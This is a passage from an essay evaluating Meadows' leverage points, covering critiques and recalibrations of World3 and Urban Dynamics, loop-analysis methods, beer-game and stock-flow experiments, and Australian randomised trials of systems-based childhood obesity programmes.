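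Forrester's result is about jobs across a whole city, which neither study measures. On migration, Jarzynka cites research from the 1970s that traced who moved into each home when its previous occupants left. The cheapest homes tended to go to people who already lived in the city. If that is still true, the loop that brings in newcomers is weaker than Forrester assumed.

### Why World3 overshoots

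Forrester built the first world model for the Club of Rome. Meadows and her colleagues then built a larger one, World3, for *The Limits to Growth*. It links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Births and investment drive two reinforcing loops, while deaths and the wearing out of capital oppose them. Industry supplies farms with fertiliser and clinics with equipment, so for a long time population and capital help each other grow. But industry also uses up resources, and both industry and farming release pollution that shortens lives and damages crops about 20 years later.

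The standard run assumes no major change in how people behave. Output and population rise through the twentieth century, then fall in the twenty-first because resources become harder to obtain. In World3, 5% of industrial capital is enough to obtain resources until 40% of the original stock has gone. When 60% has gone it takes 20% of capital, and when 70% has gone it takes half. The small economy whose machines last 20 years would stop growing as soon as a quarter of its capital was used to extract resources, because investment would then only just cover wear.

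Industry reaches this stage while using resources at close to its peak rate, so the rise from 20% to 50% is quick. Output then falls, along with food and medical care. The population keeps growing for a while because the large generations born earlier are still having children, then shrinks once deaths exceed births. If the initial resources are doubled, industry grows for longer, but collapse still follows because pollution eventually ruins the harvests.

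The economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's earlier world model in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), and some of his points also apply to World3. He complained that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from data and had left out technological progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. When Nordhaus changed those assumptions, the predictions changed dramatically. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had isolated the relationship between income and births and compared it with data in which everything else was changing too.

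Much of the dispute about resources is over how quickly the resources needed for each unit of output fall. If output grows by 3% a year and the resources needed per unit fall by 1%, total use still grows by about 2% a year. If they fall by 4%, total use shrinks. World3's builders ran the model with better technology, but they assumed that improvements would arrive late and cost money, whereas many economists expect technology to keep pace with scarcity for as long as prices make it profitable.

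### World3 against the data

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the 1972 scenarios with what had happened since and found that one ending in collapse matched most closely. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two others fitted best, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. In both, industrial output stops growing within a decade or so, but only the doubled-resources scenario goes on to collapse.

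Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer search to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight series of historical data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most peaks higher and a few years later. The parameters that changed most were all delays: the lifetime of industrial capital, the time before pollution does harm, and the time it takes to develop urban land. Large changes in these parameters did not remove the collapse, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact value of any one of them. But the search kept the model's feedback loops fixed, and a model with stronger substitution might fit the same data equally well and never collapse.

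Agreement with past data is also weak evidence here because steady growth and growth that is slowing towards a limit can look alike for decades. Suppose one quantity grows by 3% a year for ever, and another starts at 3% but slows as it nears a ceiling ten times its starting size. After 30 years the first has multiplied by 2.46 and the second by 2.32, and with ordinary errors in the data nobody could tell them apart. After 100 years they have multiplied by 20.1 and 7.6. World3's scenarios also stay close together until about 2020, so decades of good fit show that the model reproduces growth, which many models do, but are little evidence that it is right about the end of growth. A bad fit would have been more informative, since it would have counted against all the scenarios.

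Resilience, a website on sustainability, dates the start of World3's projected fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and in population to the mid-2030s. Ed Bradon criticises Forrester's earlier model in *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), pointing out that the world economy is about five times as large as in 1970 and still growing, and that the death rate from air pollution has almost halved since 1990. Both points count for less against World3, because its standard run also has output rising until about now, and it tracks long-lasting pollution, which most air pollution is not. If output is still rising in the late 2030s, the recalibrated version of World3 will be hard to defend.

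### Computing leverage inside a model

An analyst can work out exactly where the leverage lies within a model, even if the model is wrong about the world. The simplest method is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one number, running the model again and comparing the results. Jarzynka tested the extra attraction of subsidised housing this way.

In the small economy, investment adds 6.67% a year and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 1.67%. If investment becomes 1% stronger, it adds 6.73% and the economy grows by 1.73%, which is 4% faster. If wear becomes 1% stronger, growth is 3% slower. The investment loop therefore has an elasticity of 4 and the wear loop one of −3. Both figures are large because the two loops nearly cancel out, so a small change in either has a large effect on net growth.

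A model with several stocks can grow, decay and oscillate at the same time. Each of these modes of behaviour has an eigenvalue, a number that gives its speed of growth or decay and, for an oscillation, the length of its cycle. In the small economy, the only eigenvalue is the growth rate. Eigenvalue elasticity is the percentage by which an eigenvalue changes when a link or loop becomes 1% stronger. An analyst could use it to look for a loop that damps a cycle without slowing growth.

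The method takes a lot of work to apply and requires a model with smooth equations, without sudden switches. According to *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, Rogelio Oliva had to remove a stock and rewrite equations in his own model of service quality before he could apply the method, and this altered the simulation. Kampmann and Oliva (2005), in *Loop Eigenvalue Elasticity Analysis*, tried the method on three models and concluded that its usefulness depends on the kind of model and behaviour.

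The Loops That Matter method measures how much of each change in a variable came from each of its causes, without using eigenvalues. Suppose z = 2x + y, and in one time step x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5. Then z rises from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen by 4, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5. A loop's score is the product of its links' scores, with a minus sign if the loop is balancing. In the small economy, the investment loop scores 4 and the wear loop −3, equal to their elasticities, so the investment loop's share is 4/(4 + 3), or 57%.

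The two measures agree there because the model has one stock and a constant growth rate. In general, though, elasticity estimates the effect of a change, while a loop score measures each loop's share of the behaviour that has already occurred. Anything that stays constant during a run scores zero, including the share of output that the economy reinvests, even though a government might want to change that share. A high score therefore only suggests where leverage might be, and the analyst still has to change something and rerun the model. The original scores also depended on whether the modeller drew flows separately or combined them. *Improving Loops that Matter*, by Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, corrected this flaw.

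### Forty-three million loops

In *Finding the Loops that Matter*, Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020) counted 43,722,744 feedback loops in *Urban Dynamics* and 330,574 in a 2004 version of World3. Nobody could inspect them all, so the paper describes a search that starts from each stock and follows the strongest links first, repeating this throughout the simulation. In *Urban Dynamics*, the search finds 20,172 loops within 20 seconds, but fewer than 200 of them each explain at least 0.1% of the behaviour. In a model with 104 loops, it missed the eighth most important, although it found others that were nearly identical.

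The older shortcut was to study a small set of short loops that together include every link. Eberlein and Schoenberg show how this can mislead, using three rivals in an arms race. A wants to match B and to have 90% of what C has. B wants to match A and to have 110% of what C has. C wants 110% of what A has and 90% of what B has. For any two rivals alone, the ratios multiply to 1 or slightly less, so no pair would build up arms endlessly. But around the loop from A to C to B and back to A, the ratios multiply to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1, or 1.21. The shortcut leaves out the loops that include all three rivals, even though they dominate from about the fiftieth time step.

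*Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) adds that the most important loops change when the numbers in a model change. A loop that dominates at one setting may hardly matter at another, which makes it harder to produce a fixed ranking of leverage points.

### Has anyone tested Meadows' order?

The tools for testing the order by simulation have existed for years, but modellers seem to have made little use of them. *Places to intervene in a model*, an abstract for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, says that sustainability researchers have widely adopted the leverage points while the modelling literature has largely ignored them. The study uses the twelve points to sort the changes a team made to a model as stakeholders commented on it. Early comments led to deep changes, which determined what the model could do later. The revisions then became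 shallower, and even advanced analysis of feedback counted as shallow.

That is useful to people who run modelling workshops, since it suggests inviting the critics before the model's structure is fixed. But it doesn't test Meadows' ranking. A team has to decide what a model is for before it can adjust the details, so deep changes would probably come first even if changing goals did no more than changing budgets in a real institution.

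Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, goes further. He argues, without running a simulation, that Meadows's ranking of leverage points is exactly reversed in networks, where small parameters matter most and nobody can act directly on a paradigm.

A proper test would take a collection of published models, define changes of each kind before running any, and compare the results for changes of similar size or cost. The top ranks would be hard to test. A goal inside a model is usually a number, such as an 18-week limit on waits, so the analyst would have to decide whether changing it counts as rank 3 or rank 12. World3 can't add a new loop during a run, so it can't be used to test self-organisation, and it has no paradigm to transcend. The lower ranks are easier to test, but changes of the same rank can have very different effects, as changes to the car dealer's delays did.

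### Prediction, control and Dancing With Systems

Bradon thinks the problem is more basic than any particular assumption. In his view, systems analysis works on things that stay the same, can be taken apart, have few parts and allow repeated attempts at repair. He grants that Forrester reduced the swings in production at a General Electric refrigerator factory in Kentucky, but thinks a supply chain of four parts under one management is about the most the method can handle. People in societies and governments make their own plans and resist other people's, so he argues that a model of them is more likely to create false confidence than understanding.

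Bradon takes his alternative from John Gall, a paediatrician who wrote in *Systemantics* (1975) that "the system always kicks back". Gall also claimed that every complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked, while one designed from scratch "never works and cannot be patched up". Bradon's examples include Estonia, which began with electronic identity cards for signing documents and filing taxes, then over two decades added voting, prescriptions and eventually divorce. In 1954 General Bernard Schriever drew huge charts of the committees slowing America's missile programme, and used them to persuade his boss to start afresh outside the bureaucracy instead of trying to untangle it.

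Bradon picked these stories because they ended well, and he gives no examples of emergency programmes that skipped the usual rules and failed. One of the failures he cites also counts against Gall's law. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, broke down at its launch in October 2013, but within about two months engineers had patched it well enough for most users. His argument is also less hostile to Meadows than it sounds. When a system kicks back, she calls it policy resistance, and Schriever succeeded by changing who controlled the rules, which she ranks well above budgets.

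Meadows had reached much of Bradon's conclusion herself. In *Dancing With Systems* (2004), an essay that also forms part of her book, she warned that people from industrial societies who discover systems thinking are likely to make "a terrible mistake" by assuming that it offers the key to prediction and control, as she had when she was a student at MIT. In a passage that the University of Jyväskylä gives students in *How to live with systems*, she calls systems with feedback "inherently unpredictable" and "not controllable". She adds that for any goal that isn't trivial "we can't optimize", because we don't even know what to optimise.

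Meadows still thought people should try to change systems. In the essay, she recommends watching how a system behaves before interfering with it, stating one's assumptions openly so that others can challenge them, and making policies that adjust themselves. Her example is President Carter's proposed petrol tax, which would have risen and fallen with the share of America's oil that was imported. Congress would not have needed a forecast of imports, because the tax would have kept rising until imports fell. Meadows also advises taking small steps, monitoring them constantly and being willing to change course, which is similar to Gall's advice.

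This advice is harder to reconcile with her confidence in Forrester's two models. She wrote that *Urban Dynamics* had "demonstrated" that a city is better off with fewer subsidised homes, and that even its poor residents benefit. By the standard of *Dancing With Systems*, it demonstrated only that new housing might attract people faster than jobs appear. A city following the essay could build a few hundred homes, check how many tenants had come from elsewhere and whether they had found work, and then decide whether to build more.

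## Laboratory experiments on how people manage stocks and delays

A city that builds a few hundred homes and watches what happens will learn from this only if its officials can tell what caused what. Meadows thought people misjudge cause and effect in systems with feedback, and often push a leverage point the wrong way even when they find one. Researchers have tested whether people misjudge such systems by giving them small ones to run, or just to interpret, and comparing the results with the right answers.

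### The beer game

The best-known test is the beer distribution game, a board game developed at MIT to teach management students about feedback and delay. Four players run a supply chain in which customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each simulated week, each player takes in any beer that has arrived, fills as much of the incoming order as possible, and decides how much to order. Orders that a player can't fill carry over as a backlog.

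Beer arrives at least three or four weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case of backlog costs a dollar. Everyone bets a dollar, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. Players may not discuss their orders, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

At first customers buy four cases a week and each player holds 12. From week 5 until the end, customers buy eight a week. If the retailer immediately starts ordering eight, a four-week delay means that only four cases a week arrive for the next four weeks, so its stock of 12 becomes a backlog of four. To get back to 12, the retailer has to order 16 extra cases, once. But the wholesaler sees only that the retailer's orders have jumped, and can't tell a one-off catch-up from a lasting rise in demand.

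Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed games that MIT students and business executives played over four years. Of 48 games, he kept the 11 with accurate records, with 44 players in total. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the results probably overstate the players' performance a little. The table gives averages for the 11 teams.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
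| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak orders (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the peak | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customer demand rose by four cases a week, and the factory's orders rose by 28. Although customer demand changed only once, every team's orders and stocks swung up and down in a cycle of about 21 weeks.

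The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the lowest cost Sterman achieved when a computer played all four positions using a simple ordering rule and the same limited information as the players. A better rule might lower the cost further. But he chose the rule's settings by testing them on the game, including its single jump in demand, which no player could have foreseen. Hindsight therefore explains part of the tenfold gap, though probably not most of it.

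### Goods already on order

The car dealer in Meadows' model could calm her inventory by counting the cars she had already ordered. To find out whether people do this, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the weight the player gives to goods on order. A β of 1 means the player counts everything on order, and a β of 0 means the player forgets an order until the beer arrives. Orders can't go below zero.

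Suppose a player expects to sell eight cases a week, waits four weeks for deliveries and wants 12 cases in stock. The shelves are empty, but 44 cases are on the way, 32 to cover sales during the delay and 12 to refill the shelves. A player with a β of 1 orders eight, because the cases on the way already cover the shortage. A player with a β of 0 and an α of 0.65 orders about 16, and will order too much again next week. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes and ends up with too many.

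On average, players counted only 34% of what they had on order (β = 0.34), and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds. In the car-dealer model, counting more than half would rule out growing swings, however long deliveries took. The computer's best settings had a β of 1 and closed the whole gap every week. The players' problem was therefore that they overlooked orders still to arrive, not that they reacted too strongly, and they could have reacted much faster if they had counted those orders.

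Two factories show the difference. The player running the "Grizzly" factory had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 surplus cases. The player running the "Suds" factory had a β of about 1 and an α of 0.35. Their distributor's orders were even more erratic, reaching 50 cases, but this player's own orders fluctuated less than the distributor's.

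On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. When Sterman replaced the players with their own fitted rules, costs fell by only about 5%. So most of the waste came from players following a poor rule fairly consistently, and little came from erratic decisions from week to week.

### What the players blamed

After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had been buying. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell back. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some refused to believe them. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. When asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of demand.

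Better forecasting resembles the car dealer's first idea of noticing changes in sales sooner, and it would help about as little. A player with a perfect forecast can still order the same beer twice. These players didn't push a leverage point the wrong way, which is a different mistake. They never found one, because they looked for both the cause and the solution outside the system.

The game is good evidence that structure drives behaviour, because students and executives with quite different ordering habits all produced the same kind of cycle. But the computer benchmark, which had the same delays, costs and lack of information, spent a tenth as much as the players. The physical structure of the supply chain therefore made the swings easy to cause but not inevitable. They also required the common human habit of paying too little attention to what is already on the way.

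Time pressure and unpredictable teammates may have made the players' results worse, but neither was necessary to produce large cycles. In an earlier experiment that Sterman describes, each person worked alone, making investment decisions for a simulated economy, with complete information and no time limit. These players also produced large cycles and neglected what they had already ordered.

### The department store

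People might do badly at the beer game just because there is too much to keep track of. A simpler set of experiments removes the feedback and the delays and leaves one stock, one inflow and one outflow. In 2000 Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water running in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed, which fewer than half did correctly.

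*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) describes a series of experiments with a similar problem about a department store. Readers can try one version here before going on. The figures show how many people enter and leave each minute.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
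| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

Participants had to say when the most people entered the store, when the most left, and when the most and the fewest were inside.

The first two questions only test whether someone can read the table, and the answers are minutes 4 and 11. The other two don't require a running total. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, which is the case up to minute 6. In minute 7 the flows are equal, and after that the store empties, so it is fullest around minute 7. It is emptiest at the end, because 24 more people leave than enter after minute 7, while only 12 more enter than leave before it. Of the 78 MIT students who saw this table, 54% knew when the store was fullest and 45% knew when it was emptiest.

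The original version used a line graph covering 30 minutes. Cronin and colleagues gave it to 173 students, mostly at MIT, all of whom had taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to think the store was fullest when it was filling fastest and emptiest when it was emptying fastest. A hospital manager who made the same mistake would think the waiting list had peaked when its growth began to slow.

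### Drawing the stock in the shape of the flow

Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock should look like its flows. To test for it, they showed each of 282 MIT students a graph with one of eight patterns of people entering and leaving a store, and asked them to draw the number of people inside. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, with the share ranging from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

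Some of these errors are more serious than others. In one pattern the inflow rises steadily above a constant outflow, so the number of people should rise faster and faster. Most students who got this wrong drew a rising straight line. They knew that the number was rising and missed only that the rise was speeding up. In another pattern the inflow rises but stays below the outflow, so the number of people keeps falling. About 18% of the students given that pattern copied the rising inflow. They drew the number of people rising while more people left than came in, an error that could send a policy in the wrong direction.

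People can easily confuse stocks with flows in public debates. Cutting a government's deficit doesn't reduce its debt, which falls only when there is a surplus. Similarly, the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising until emissions fall to the rate at which natural processes remove it. Cronin and colleagues cite experiments in which most adults assumed that the amount in the atmosphere follows the same pattern as emissions. Someone who believes this will think that stabilising emissions is enough to stabilise the amount in the atmosphere.

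### How much of the error comes from the question?

To test whether people fail because the question is badly presented, Cronin and colleagues tried shorter data, other formats and other stories. The table shows how many people answered the two questions about the stock correctly. CMU is Carnegie Mellon University and GMU is George Mason University.

| Version | People | When fullest | When emptiest |
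| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line graph, 30 minutes | 173, mostly MIT | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63, MIT | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64, MIT | 69% | 55% |
| Table, 12 minutes | 78, MIT | 54% | 45% |
| Written sentences, 12 minutes | 59, MIT | 47% | 42% |
| Story about a store | 18, CMU | 22% | 17% |
| Story about a bathtub | 13, CMU | 23% | 31% |
| Story about two cars | 16, CMU | 38% | 31% |
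| No reward | 37, GMU | 19% | 22% |
| Could leave early if right, first attempt | 32, GMU | 16% | 13% |

None of the changes to format, story or reward made a statistically significant difference on these two questions, and Cronin and colleagues conclude that people don't understand accumulation. But the figures don't rule out a moderate effect of presentation. People shown bar graphs did better than those shown line graphs by 17 percentage points on one question and 14 on the other, and the 17-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The groups used to compare stories had between 13 and 18 people each, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

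Participants scored much higher when other researchers changed the task. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment with 277 people of varied backgrounds, aged 18 to 75. About 80% answered correctly when the problem was purely verbal, whatever its topic. Slight changes, such as telling people the stock's starting level, also cut errors considerably.

The department-store graph doesn't show how many people were inside at the beginning. That number isn't needed to tell when the store was fullest, but a careful person might think it is, and "can't be determined" was one of the permitted answers. In the original experiment, 17% chose that answer for the fullest minute and 25% for the emptiest. Some of them may have understood accumulation quite well but misjudged what the question required.

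Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, go further and report "completely opposite results" depending on the description, the wording of the questions and the graphs. The easy questions about flows might put people in the wrong frame of mind for the questions about stocks. Cronin and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by giving half of their first group the stock questions first. The order made no difference, but everyone still saw all four questions on the same sheet.

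The critics disagree about which presentation helps. According to *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, replacing line graphs with pictograms was the only format change that had strongly improved performance until then. That claim is hard to reconcile with 80% correct on verbal problems, or with the 47% and 42% that MIT students scored when they read the numbers in sentences. "Verbal" probably covers tasks of very different difficulty, since a paragraph containing 24 numbers is hardly easier than a table.

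Format clearly matters, so the scores from the original graph shouldn't be taken as the share of adults who understand stocks. They are still useful, because officials and managers get much of their information from graphs of monthly flows with no starting stock. If a different chart would prevent a mistake, the easiest remedy is to use it. A health service could plot the size of its waiting list next to referrals and treatments, so that nobody has to work it out from the flows.

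Format can't explain all the errors, however. Cronin and colleagues asked 37 students to imagine a store that starts empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute, and to write how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The problem gave the starting number and asked for the stock directly, so these errors are hard to attribute to the graph.

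### Practice and training

General education doesn't seem to prevent these errors. In the first department-store group, 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Calculus deals with this relationship between a stock and its flows, but students who had passed calculus exams did not think to use it.

People improve slowly when they are told which of their answers are wrong. The George Mason students who could leave early handed in their answers, found out which ones were wrong, and tried again with the same graph for up to an hour. They did no better on the second attempt than on the first. By the sixth, 81% had found when the store was fullest and 84% when it was emptiest, and nobody else succeeded after that. These figures may overstate what the students learned, because anyone who keeps guessing at the same graph can find the right answers by elimination.

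The problem about the initially empty store was meant as a warm-up, but it also provides a small test of whether understanding carries over. Right after it, the students answered the usual four questions about a five-minute graph. They scored 27% and 38% on the two stock questions, against 8% and 16% for a similar group that had no warm-up. Among students who had added up the stock correctly in the warm-up, the scores were 53% and 68%, so about half of them couldn't say, a few minutes later, when a similar stock was at its highest.

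A larger experiment with 400 people, *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, tested two low-effort ways of improving performance, on the theory that people do better when they think analytically. It found that people performed as poorly as usual and that several variables can influence their answers. A full course in system dynamics gives people far more practice than one warm-up question, so the warm-up's limited effect doesn't show that such courses fail. A convincing test of a course would compare its students with similar people who hadn't taken it, and would use problems very different from those taught in class, because students who improve on department store problems may only have learned how to solve that kind of problem.

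Cronin and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people who ran simulated systems learned slowly, even with repeated trials, unlimited time and rewards for doing well. The beer game suggests why, since a player who blames the customers will spend the next game trying to predict them, and may play for years without discovering the real cause. Sterman planned a more targeted exercise, in which managers at an insurance company would play a game based on their own claims department. He would then work out the rule each manager was following and show them where it went wrong.

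### From players to institutions

Companies have order books, software, specialists and years of experience with the same products, whereas the players in the experiment are four strangers who are forbidden to talk. Sterman finds it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have on order. He suspects that in real markets the neglect happens between firms. When office rents are high, each developer knows about its own half-finished building but not about everyone else's, so together they build too much. Commercial property, farm commodities and machine tools all have long delays and secretive competitors, and all are prone to booms and busts.

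If he is right, the beer players' mistake appears in the market as a whole even though no individual in it makes it. Training managers would then achieve little, but a public register of buildings under construction might achieve a lot if developers acted on it. The laboratory results don't show which of these explanations is right, because in the game the player who forgets the outstanding orders is also the one who placed them.

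American industry shows the same broad pattern as the game. Between 1947 and 1987, the output of consumer goods typically strayed about 6% from its trend and the output of raw materials about 10%, with materials lagging behind. This amplification is much milder than in the game, where the standard deviation of the factory's orders was more than twice that of the retailer's. The industrial pattern also has other possible causes. For instance, when interest rates rise, people may put off buying cars but not soap, and cars use far more steel.

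The experiments provide little evidence about Meadows' ranking, and that evidence is hard to reconcile with it. The computer that cut the cost of the beer game by 90% had the same goal, rules, delays and information as the players. Only four numbers in the ordering rule were different, and Meadows ranks numbers lowest. She could answer that these numbers set the strength of a loop, which she treats as an exception, or that counting goods on order amounts to adding a balancing loop.

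An experimenter could compare kinds of intervention more fairly by randomly assigning beer-game teams to get faster deliveries, see what customers were buying, or be allowed to talk. The effects of changing delays, information and rules could then all be measured in dollars of team costs. The resulting ranking would still apply to only one supply chain, since halving delivery times might help more than sharing sales figures there but less in another.

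## Randomised trials of community programmes built on systems thinking

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria have tested systems thinking on whole communities through three programmes to prevent childhood obesity, whose causes in homes, schools, shops and streets affect one another. Healthy Together Victoria ran from 2012 to 2016 in 12 areas, with 11 others for comparison. WHO STOPS, from 2015 to 2019, and RESPOND, from 2019 to 2022, each compared five communities in the programme with five outside it. In all three, areas were chosen at random to take part. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, so a later difference between them is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, such as the one in Meadows' story about factories that had to report their pollution publicly.

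### How the programmes worked

*Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity* (Allender, Millar and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan for WHO STOPS. The trial relied on group model building, in which people involved in a problem draw a model of it together. In each community, researchers ran three workshops for parents and for leaders from councils, schools, clubs, health services and businesses. Participants listed what they thought caused obesity in their town and joined the causes with arrows to make a causal loop diagram. A hypothetical group might notice that when more parents drive their children to school, the roads feel more dangerous, so even more parents drive.

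A larger group then used the diagram and examples of measures that had worked elsewhere to choose what to do. Jacobs, Strugnell and colleagues (2021) list some of the resulting measures in *The impact of a community-based intervention on weight, weight-related behaviours*. Communities set up drop-off zones so that children would walk the last 800 metres to school, built a footpath, improved the food in school canteens and removed sugary drinks from health services. A local health organisation provided staff to keep the plans moving.

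RESPOND used the same kind of workshops, but local people ran them. Allender, Gaskin and colleagues report in *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes* (2024) that researchers trained staff from health services, councils and schools in two-day courses and ten shorter sessions. Those staff then led workshops for 10 to 20 leaders in each area, and opened the third workshop to the wider community. The actions that followed included markets for local produce, signposted walking routes and training in how to lobby for change.

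Healthy Together Victoria was a much larger government programme. *Building a Prevention System* explains that it was designed to replace an older system of health promotion that critics considered fragmented and short-term. *Healthy together Victoria and childhood obesity* (Strugnell, Millar and colleagues, 2016) describes a workforce of more than 170 people who helped schools, nurseries and workplaces become healthier, and who worked with food sellers, town planners and sports centres. It doesn't mention residents drawing causal loop diagrams. The programme therefore tests systems thinking as a government policy, but provides little evidence about the workshops.

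### Effects on weight

All three evaluations measured children's body mass index (BMI) as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a child's age and sex. They also scored quality of life from 0 to 100 with a 23-question survey about physical health, feelings, friendships and school. The table shows how much more these measures changed in the programme areas than in the comparison areas. Negative numbers for BMI and positive numbers for quality of life favour the programme. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. The figures come from *Healthy together Victoria and childhood obesity study* (Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues, 2024), *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies* (Le, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) and the RESPOND paper.

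| Programme | Period | Ages | BMI z-score | Quality of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy Together Victoria | 2014–2016 | 13–16 | −0.07 (−0.23 to 0.09) | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
| WHO STOPS, first two years | 2015–2017 | 7–12 | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) | 2.3 (0.0 to 4.6) |
| WHO STOPS, all four years | 2015–2019 | 7–12 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.3) |
| RESPOND | 2019–2022 | 7–12 | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | 3.9 (1.0 to 6.9) |

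(The Healthy Together paper seems to have the labels of its three quality-of-life scores in the wrong order, because the overall score has to lie between its two parts. The table uses the score that does.)

The main WHO STOPS paper, *Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021), reports a statistically significant result for BMI in its abstract (p = 0.031). This means that BMI changed differently over time in the two groups, not that the programme lowered it. BMI fell in the programme communities until 2017, then rose until 2019. After four years the estimate slightly favoured the communities outside the programme, and every confidence interval for the programme's effect on BMI includes zero.

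The researchers suggested that the reversal happened because they had cut back their support after the first two years. If so, it resembles the trap of shifting the burden to the intervenor, since the communities had come to depend on outside help. But the early improvement was not clearly different from the change in the comparison communities, so the programme may not have caused it. RESPOND trained local staff partly to avoid such dependence.

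RESPOND's abstract concludes that the programme "had positive effects on BMIz", although the data are consistent with anything from a large fall to a modest rise. The estimate was −0.19 (−0.48 to 0.10) for girls and −0.02 (−0.32 to 0.27) for boys. The share of children who were overweight or obese changed by −5.4 percentage points (−13.6 to 2.7) relative to the comparison areas. Allender and colleagues argue against judging the programme only by statistical significance, because the pandemic left them with too few children. The small sample is a good reason not to call RESPOND a failure, but the trial still isn't evidence that the programme worked.

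The best result on body size came from Healthy Together Victoria, where average waist measurements improved by 2.0 cm relative to the comparison areas (−3.5 to −0.5). The improvement was 2.5 cm among boys (−4.6 to −0.5), and there was no significant difference among girls. However, the researchers' 2016 plan was to use waist measurements to count students with abdominal obesity, and the proportion of these students differed by only 1.7 percentage points (−7.0 to 3.6).

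Jacobs, Backholer and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of community‐based childhood obesity prevention interventions in Australia*, pooled these three programmes with three earlier ones, which gave a more precise estimate from about 25,000 measurements. BMI z-scores rose in both groups, but by 0.036 less where there was a programme (−0.065 to −0.007). The effect is probably real but very small. The earlier programmes weren't randomised, and because not all six used causal loop diagrams, the result is evidence for community programmes in general. The benefit seemed greatest in poorer areas, but that finding was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the earlier programmes.

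### Behaviour and quality of life

In WHO STOPS, children in the programme communities ate less takeaway food relative to children in the other communities (p = 0.034). In Jacobs and colleagues' 2021 analysis, the share of children eating takeaway at most once a week improved by 8.5 percentage points in better-off schools (1.5 to 15.6) and 2.9 points in poorer schools (−3.8 to 9.6), relative to the comparison schools. The difference between the two types of school could easily be due to chance.

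Girls in the programme communities also drank more water. The result for boys' snacks is unclear. The main paper's abstract says that boys ate more unhealthy snacks, but the 2021 analysis describes the same finding as an improvement. The abstract may misreport a rise in the share of boys who rarely ate snacks as a rise in snacking.

Findings about subgroups are especially unreliable in trials of this size. In WHO STOPS, the share of children who were active enough rose by 21.1 points relative to the comparison group in better-off schools (6.5 to 35.7) and fell by 1.4 in poorer ones (−10.9 to 8.1). In the pooled analysis, however, activity improved more in poorer areas. Results for sugary drinks also conflicted. In Healthy Together Victoria, the share of students drinking less than one a day rose by 5.3 points relative to the comparison areas (0.7 to 9.9), and by 8.5 among boys (0.6 to 16.5),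 but across all the pooled programmes it fell by 3.3 points (−6.4 to −0.2).

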